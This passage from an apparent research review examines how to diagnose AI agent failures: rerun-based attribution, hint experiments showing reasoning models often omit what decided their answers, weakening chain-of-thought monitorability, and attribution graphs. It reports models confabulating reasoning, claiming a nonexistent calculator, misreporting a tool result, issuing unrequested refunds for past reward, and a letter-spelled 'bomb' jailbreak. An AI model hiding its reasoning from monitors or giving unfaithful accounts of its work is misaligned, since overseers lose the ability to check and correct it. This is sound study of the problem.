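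Failures with several causes are even harder to trace. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one marked error in 81.1% of the 143 traces in another benchmark, TRAIL. Suppose the museum team misread the price and also gave its answer in dollars instead of euros. Fixing either mistake alone would leave the answer wrong, so a real rerun could not reveal a single decisive step. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by assuming that everything after the correction goes right. In a set of 50 telecommunications traces, Jiang and colleagues allow each failure to have several causes, but SIRCA found at least one labelled cause in only 47.3% of the traces.

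Random variation also complicates reruns. Suppose an agent would succeed in 40% of reruns from a certain step without any edit. The chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so under CausalFlow's scoring rule a useless edit would usually make the step look responsible. This problem doesn't arise when reruns always give the same result, such as when running a fixed program. The remedy, much as in *Causal Agent Replay*, is to compare success rates over many reruns with and without the edit.

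### Good outcomes from bad decisions

All of these methods begin with a failure, but an agent can also reach an acceptable outcome for a bad reason. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks for news of a delayed parcel. The agent immediately issues a refund that nobody asked for. The customer may be delighted, and the trace shows no error, but the agent's memory contains a record that past refunds earned high scores.

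Qian and colleagues look for the text that made an action more likely. They show the model its history one piece at a time and calculate the probability of the action a that it eventually took. The gain from piece Cᵢ is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of a refund is 2% after the customer's message, 3% after the delivery record and 40% after the memory. The delivery record's gain is log(0.03/0.02), or about 0.4, and the memory's is log(0.40/0.03), or about 2.6, so the memory is the most likely cause of the refund. The method then scores each sentence in the memory by how much removing it lowers the probability of a refund, and by how well the sentence supports the refund on its own.

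The researchers tested this on eight cases they had constructed, using Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial adviser agent instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method pointed to an earlier message in which the user said that buying an expensive laptop had been worthwhile. This explanation is plausible, and the removal test gives it more support than a guess from reading the trace would have. But eight cases are few, and the gains depend on order, so if two messages contain the same information, the first may get most of the credit.

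### Why the right step may still be unexplained

In the museum example, a full trace could show that the web agent received both the adult and child prices. This would rule out a missing price, but the agent could still have misread the row labels or taken the last number on the page. Replacing €9 with €15 would fix the run in either case, so a successful repair wouldn't show which error occurred. Reordering the prices and rerunning step 2 might, because this changes the input to the decision instead of overwriting its output.

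Comparing many traces can reveal a recurring mistake. One report in *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) covers 112 wrong answers for which an agent had used Python. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. A developer can use this finding to decide what to look for in future runs, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the wrong model.

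Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activations were from those in successful runs. This distance distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for trace length, but they couldn't say what the unusual activations represented. The web agent may also have written a reason in the trace before reporting €9, but that reason may not be what led to the choice.

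## Reasoning models given a hint: does the written reasoning report what decided the answer?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Many agents run on them, so a trace often includes a stated reason for each action. To check whether a stated reason is the real one, researchers need cases where they already know what decided the answer. They create such cases by planting a hint in a question, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

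### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls the foundational demonstration for modern language models. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the start of a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that their explanations never mentioned the reordering.

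Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types in this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer, say B.
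2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of cases where the hint changed the answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

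Yanda Chen and colleagues found that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Young, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure modestly and then stopped helping. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who debugs agents, because training can also teach an agent shortcuts that its trace may not mention.

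### Twelve newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Several of the models were released in late 2025 or early 2026. The five types of hint that add text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning disclosed the hint for 69.7% of them. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't reliably disclose hints more often.

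These figures don't show that disclosure has improved since 2025. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, but with more explicit hints and a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The online version of the model may also have changed. A disclosure rate therefore depends heavily on the wording of the hint and on the judge.

Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor, and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

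| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Disclosed, Claude judge | Disclosed, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

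The gap between mentioning the hint and being judged to rely on it is widest in the professor row. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the Claude judge did not find that their reasoning relied on the professor's view. A model might write that the professor favours C, decide to check independently, and then produce an argument for C. An investigator who took that argument at face value would be misled, but the mention of the professor would still give them something to test.

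Some of the changed answers may have been accidents, because almost any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to position (A), and models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If the other hints produced accidental changes at that rate, accidents would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. This could partly explain the low disclosure rate in that row.

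A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their answers. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many may have replied briefly without giving any reasons. Either way, a developer who stores only an agent's final messages loses most of the acknowledgements.

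### How much silence tells an investigator

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading note caused an agent's mistake. The agent's reasoning doesn't mention the note. Assume that the agent discloses such notes in 70% of the cases where they decide its answer, and never mentions them otherwise. The chance that the note was the cause is then

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.23

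With a disclosure rate of 25%, the chance is 0.43, barely lower than before the investigator read the reasoning. Removing the note and rerunning the step would be a much better test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider option C and find an argument that changes its answer. Reasoning that reported only this argument would be incomplete but would still describe part of the computation. The paper also warns against relying on keyword searches, since a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

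Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of those answers must be wrong. A bias towards "yes" could explain both, but the model's written reasoning would not mention it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* discusses the opposite problem, in which a model writes down a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have corrected the error without writing the correction down. An investigator who finds a mistake in an agent's written reasoning therefore can't assume that it affected the agent's action.

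### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

The hint experiment may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A hint gives the answer away, so a model can follow it without writing any steps. But if a model can't complete a long calculation within its activations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and an investigator can read them too. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weaker evidence about its written reasoning on such tasks. Young attributes a related argument to Baker and colleagues, that written reasoning can be informative enough for monitoring without being a perfect record of the computation.

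This is a good argument, but it covers only the steps a model needs to write out. The flight agent might have to write out a comparison of prices in three currencies, but it can prefer the top row without writing anything. An agent can also record a difficult calculation correctly without saying why it chose that calculation.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. It compared models that write their reasoning in words with models that replace the words with a few internal numerical states. Detection depended less on the form of the reasoning than on the task and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could see. One relevant property of the task was whether the correct answer limits the reasoning that could support it. For example, a model can argue plausibly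 for several answers to a history question, but it has little room to invent a derivation for a sum.

### Measuring the influence of one sentence

A model reads its own written reasoning as it continues, so a sentence can affect the answer even if the reasoning as a whole is a poor explanation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this effect by resampling:

1. Choose a sentence in the model's reasoning.
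2. Keep everything up to and including that sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the final answers.
3. Go back to just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there, so that it writes a new sentence in that place each time.
4. Discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the original one.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

For the comparison, they used a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

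importance = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the original sentence stays, q(a) is the share when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it, and the sum is over all answers.

Suppose the possible answers are 19 and 20. With the original sentence, 80 of 100 runs end in 19. In another 100 runs without it, the model writes an equivalent sentence 40 times, and the researchers discard those runs. Of the other 60, 18 end in 19 and 42 in 20, so q is 0.3 for 19 and 0.7 for 20. The importance is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence with no effect would score zero. If the researchers had kept the 40 equivalent runs and 32 of them had ended in 19, the score would have been about 0.22, because they would have been comparing the original sentence partly with its equivalents.

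In one of their real examples, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, for a total of 20. But the first 6 needs only three (110), so the correct answer is 19. As the model pursues its first idea, the share of runs that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply.

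An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has chosen a better approach but hasn't yet done the calculation. Across 20 pieces of reasoning from one 14-billion-parameter model, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. A developer who finds a wrong number in an agent's reasoning should also look at the earlier decision to calculate it.

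Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a test inside the network, in which they blocked the model from using a chosen sentence when it processed later text and measured how its predictions changed. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 pieces of reasoning, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They expected some disagreement, since resampling also captures indirect effects, but a correlation this low is weak support for either measure. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The average piece of reasoning had 144 sentences, so testing every position would take about 14,400 runs.

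A high score shows that a sentence influences the answer, but not why the model wrote it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write "Wait, maybe it's C", that sentence could score highly although the opinion was the original cause. Scores can also mislead when an answer has several sufficient causes, as reruns of failed traces can. If the opinion can still lead the model to C after any one sentence is removed, every sentence will score low. An investigator would also need to resample with the opinion removed.

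### Unwritten concepts in a repeated game

Some influences on a model's answer may never appear in its written reasoning. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for such influences in a model that played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model played 30 rounds against each opponent and could see only the last ten. Each opponent followed a fixed strategy unknown to the model.

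The researchers stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and had it identify its opponent from a list and then pick an action. When the opponent always cooperated, the model identified it 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% of the time afterwards. The average probability the model gave to defecting, the best action, rose from 0.27 to 0.83.

Against tit-for-tat, an opponent that copies the model's previous move, the best action is to cooperate. The probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 to 0.35 during the reasoning. The model identified the opponent about half the time both before and after reasoning, so worse identification can't fully explain the drop. Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperating against almost every opponent, which happened to be right for tit-for-tat.

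Tirapongprasert and colleagues blame premature commitment to a wrong belief. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had picked the right one at some earlier point. But it answered the question after every sentence, so it had many chances to pick the right opponent briefly. Against tit-for-tat, its belief typically settled only 88% of the way through the reasoning, which looks more like a late change than an early commitment. Some of the errors were also reasonable, because after ten rounds in which both players defect, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects.

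The researchers used a Jacobian lens to find concepts that the model didn't write down. This tool estimates how activations in a middle layer affect the words the model will produce at that point or later, and lists the most likely ones. In one round, "exploit" and related words appeared in the list 605 tokens before the model wrote "exploit". In 70.6% of rounds across all the games, words such as "punish" and "retaliate" appeared in the lists but not in the written reasoning. The figure was 96.9% for a group containing "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", but only 2.4% for words about reciprocity.

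The model may not have secretly feared exploitation. The researchers counted a concept as present if it appeared among the top 20 words at any position, so a long piece of reasoning offered thousands of chances for a match. They also matched exact words, so a model that wrote about an opponent "taking advantage" would count as not mentioning exploitation. They left for future work the test of whether suppressing these concepts changes the model's moves, so the unwritten concepts may not have caused any bad move.

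### Asking another model to explain

Some systems use a second language model to explain the agent's actions to the people in charge. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests such explanations with an agent that adjusts electricity generation using German demand data. The agent keeps an explicit estimate of demand and isn't itself a language model, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the agent's actual state.

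In the chosen cases, the agent moved generation in the wrong direction although its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction more highly. The explainer received the observed demand, the agent's estimates and forecast, and a label such as "increase generation", and had to explain the action in one sentence. As explainers, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. Their explanations used correct numbers to present the mistake as caution about costs, a way to smooth demand, or a response to the forecast.

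Raval and colleagues call these rates of 80% to 95% upper bounds because the prompt asked why the agent chose the action, told the explainer that the choice was deliberate, and discouraged it from discussing the mathematics. They didn't record how they selected the 20 cases, all of which come from about eight days of data. The actions were also wrong only in a narrow sense, since a change of 5 megawatts makes no practical difference to a 50-gigawatt grid.

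A more basic problem with using this design for diagnosis is that the explainer never saw the planner's ratings of the alternatives. It could not know why the agent preferred one action to another and could only guess from the numbers, which is confabulation even when the guess is right.

The explainers also missed a fault in the agent's inputs. For ten hours, the researchers fed the agent demand readings that were 600 megawatts too high, which shifted its estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from this period contained any doubt about the readings. But the agent's normal error was about 403 megawatts, and the researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected the shift.

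Raval and colleagues suggest asking the explainer to compare the chosen action with the next-best one, but didn't test this. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, which gives the suggestion some support. The comparison would be more useful if the explainer also received the planner's ratings.

### Newer models write down less of what they compute

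The argument about hard tasks depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount is growing. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of new models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

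One of the tests required models to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes. The jump is large, though these times are estimates of difficulty and a mathematics problem isn't an agent's task. Constantin (2026) had reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers believed the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

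OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to ordinary progress. Developers first train a model to predict text, and later to reason or follow instructions. OpenAI found that models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two abilities. If this holds, building better models will make written reasoning less necessary, whether or not developers intend it.

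Training can also make written reasoning more useful to monitors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. They tried it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to monitors, and it helped all three. It also made the reasoning of other models more relevant to their final answers. But reasoning can help a reader predict an answer without revealing what caused it. If a model chooses C because of a hint but argues at length for C on other grounds, a reader can easily predict the answer without learning about the hint.

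For an investigator, the main change is that a missing step is weaker evidence that the model skipped it than it was when models needed to write out such work. If the flight agent's reasoning contains no comparison of dates, a newer model may still have compared them in its activations, got the comparison wrong, and written only the result. Resampling can't test a sentence that the model never wrote, but an investigator can still change the dates and run the step again. To see how the model gets from the dates to its choice, the investigator has to look inside the network, as researchers did when they traced a model working backwards from an answer that a user suggested.

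## A model that works backwards from a suggested answer: tracing a computation feature by feature

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it a problem that required multiplying this cosine by 5. They added to the prompt that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model put the cosine at 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

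A reader couldn't tell from the model's written working where 0.8 came from. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had combined the user's suggested answer, 4, with the 5 it was about to multiply by. In effect, it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. A hint experiment can show that a suggestion changed the answer, but this trace also showed how the model used the suggestion.

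Lindsey and colleagues compared this with two similar prompts. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it computed the square root of 64. In the other, it needed the same cosine but had no suggested answer to work back from. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace contained no sign of a real calculation. It was probably guessing, though the researchers can't rule out a computation that their method missed.

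### Turning activations into features

The part of each layer that transforms every token's list separately is called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and its units are neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace a computation neuron by neuron. The most famous example, according to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them.

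A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It turns an activation h into a long list of features, most of which are zero, and rebuilds h from the rest. Each feature has a strength fᵢ and a fixed direction dᵢ, so the rebuilt activation is ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … In a simple version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

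Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for cheese and (0.7, 0.7) for chess. The activation (1.4, 1.4) could be 2 units of chess, or 1.4 units of France plus 1.4 of cheese. Both rebuild it exactly, but the penalty is 2λ for chess and 2.8λ for the pair, so training favours chess, which is the wrong reading if the text was about French cheese.

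Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features people could interpret, which showed that the method works on large commercial models as well as small ones.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A transcoder is better suited to that because it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features, so it can take the MLP's place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for the cosine example had 30 million features.

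### Building the graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output on one prompt, and how strongly. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Swap every MLP for transcoder features. The result is called the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and correct the replacement. An error term at each point adds whatever the features failed to reproduce. The attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, stay fixed at their original values.
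3. Calculate the links between features. With attention fixed, the effect of a source s on a target t is A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight of the connection.
4. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

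Without the corrections in step 2, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but only because the error terms make up any remaining difference. The two models could still reach the same output in different ways.

In an invented version of the cosine graph, feature A responds to the user's 4 and has an activation of 2. Feature B responds to the coming multiplication by 5 and has an activation of 1. Feature C represents "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". The weight from A to C is 0.6, the weight from B to C is 0.9, and an error term adds 0.3. C's total input is

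(2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.9) + 0.3 = 2.4

C is active only if its input passes a threshold, say 1. Here it does, and C's activation is 2.4. If the weight from C to the output "8" is 1.5, that link adds 2.4 × 1.5 = 3.6 to the output's score. A direct link from A, with a weight of 0.1, adds only 0.2, so pruning would probably remove it. The remaining graph leads from the 4 and the 5, through the division, to the 8. An eighth of C's input comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

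Researchers can also use the graph to predict the effect of changing A's activation from 2 to −2. C's input would fall to −1.2 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 0, switching C off, and the score for "8" would fall from 3.8 to −0.2. The researchers then test this prediction by making the same change in the original model.

### Checking the graph in the original model

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each main group of features in the cosine example. Suppressing the features for "say 8" or for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" made the model less likely to give a value beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or the division also moved its answer away from 0.8.

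They then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, it always ended at the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. These results are especially good evidence because they don't depend on the transcoder or on anyone's labels for the features.

Some of the checks inside the network are less informative because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer when they suppress a feature, which guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Cross-layer features can also write directly to distant layers, so a graph might show a single link where the original model takes several steps.

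Even a successful check can leave details unexplained. When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

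Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same problem as Meloux and colleagues with some saliency maps. Meloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. Changing the suggested answer was one such test, because a model that was really calculating the cosine would have given the same value each time.

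### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model computed. They also began the cosine experiment with a clear guess about what they would find, which someone investigating an unexplained failure often doesn't have.

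The graph doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, researchers can see what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. This is a serious gap for debugging, since a developer would want to know why the model worked backwards instead of admitting that it couldn't calculate the cosine.

A graph also omits features that should have been active but weren't. In one test, a prompt spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model wrote the word and a sentence of instructions before refusing. The graph showed that the model had assembled the word from separate letters without representing its meaning beforehand. The graph couldn't show why the model didn't refuse once it had written the word.

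Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model hadn't connected the word with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb at the point where the model wrote the word, which could make it refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response. The comparison supports their diagnosis, but they had to think of the missing feature themselves.

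### Questions from a user who states a harmful purpose

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. Attention compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and the better they match, the more information moves from the earlier token to the current one. Features contribute to both the query and the key, so researchers can calculate which pairs of features raise or lower the match.

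Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this approach to a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two options each. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They considered three explanations:

- **The model no longer represents the right answer as right.** This was mostly false. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases.
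- **Attention selects the right option, and a later layer reverses the choice.** This was false too, because attention itself often went to the wrong option.
- **Refusal features interfere with attention.** The evidence supported this one. A single feature, usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else, had a strong effect on the attention heads that select answers. Suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%.

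The refusal feature reduced attention to text that activated features for harm, and had almost no interaction with the features for correct answers. Both options then received similar attention, and the model often chose the wrong one. An accuracy near 50% fits this account, since a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero.

This explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the harm features on the correct option didn't consistently fix the problem, as it should have if they were the whole cause. Strengthening them on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Part of the effect also passes through error terms that the researchers haven't explained, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The model scored 100% before its later training, which suggests that this training introduced the problem, but the researchers don't know which training examples caused it.

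### Switching between 24 and 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a failure the company calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24. It repeatedly derived 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again. It wrote that it was typing 48 by accident and that a demon had possessed it. It gave 48 as its final answer, although its last line of algebra gave 24.

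The training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. An attribution graph traced the final 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. For a token in the problem, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its correct working.

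The diagnosis is convincing because the wrong label is independent evidence for it, and Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong labels. It also suggests that correcting the label is more likely to help than more geometry training. But the card includes no test in which the researchers suppressed the "say 48" feature. They did not see this kind of distressed switching in ordinary pilot use.

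In a second case from the card, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was trying to deceive the user. The graph pointed to a more innocent cause. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and attention to that earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output.

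The deception features did become active after the model wrote 491, and the activation oracle also described the response as deceptive at that point. But activity after the number can't have caused the model to write it. Anthropic concluded that the model had substituted its own answer without intending to deceive, then represented the result as misleading. Someone who looked only at which features were active, and not when, could easily have misdiagnosed the fault.

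### Neurons or learned features

Not everyone agrees that researchers need a second network to find useful units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the circuit that first introduced superposition, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the early evidence. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related functions.

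On this view, many neurons that seem to mix concepts first detected one concept and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on how researchers treat weak activations and on what they count as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a comparison with random text, written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire in a passage. But the paper acknowledges that some neurons have unrelated roles.

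*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports a similar but narrower claim. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, which otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that adds different concepts on different occasions.

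Attribution graphs can use either kind of unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for tracing computation through neurons and applied it to state-capital questions like the one about Dallas. They found that neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features. Using neurons avoids training a transcoder and any distortion it introduces.

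The case for learned features is partly practical. Ameisen and colleagues agree that neurons can give useful graphs, but found that cross-layer transcoders made the graphs simpler and easier to interpret, enough to justify the extra resources they require. Their replacement models have roughly a hundred active features per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 per token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest, though this was a smaller share of its neurons.

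Those figures come from different models, and so few features are active partly because error terms absorb what the features miss. Still, nobody can read a graph with 286,000 neurons per token, so an investigator would have to prune it heavily too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection, that how interpretable a network seems depends on the prompts researchers examine. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text might behave differently in the unusual situations where agents tend to fail.

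Practical tests don't clearly favour either side. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a network, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Learned features aren't a safe default for agents either. Researchers studying a web agent that chose nonexistent page elements found that sparse autoencoders can fail on agent data.

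## A web agent that chooses page elements that do not exist

A web agent carries out tasks on websites by clicking, scrolling and typing. Aghzal and colleagues studied one that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, as it attempted 300 tasks on live sites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the model wrote something that wasn't on the list.

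One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a site that sells used cars. The model tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top, which opens the list of cars.

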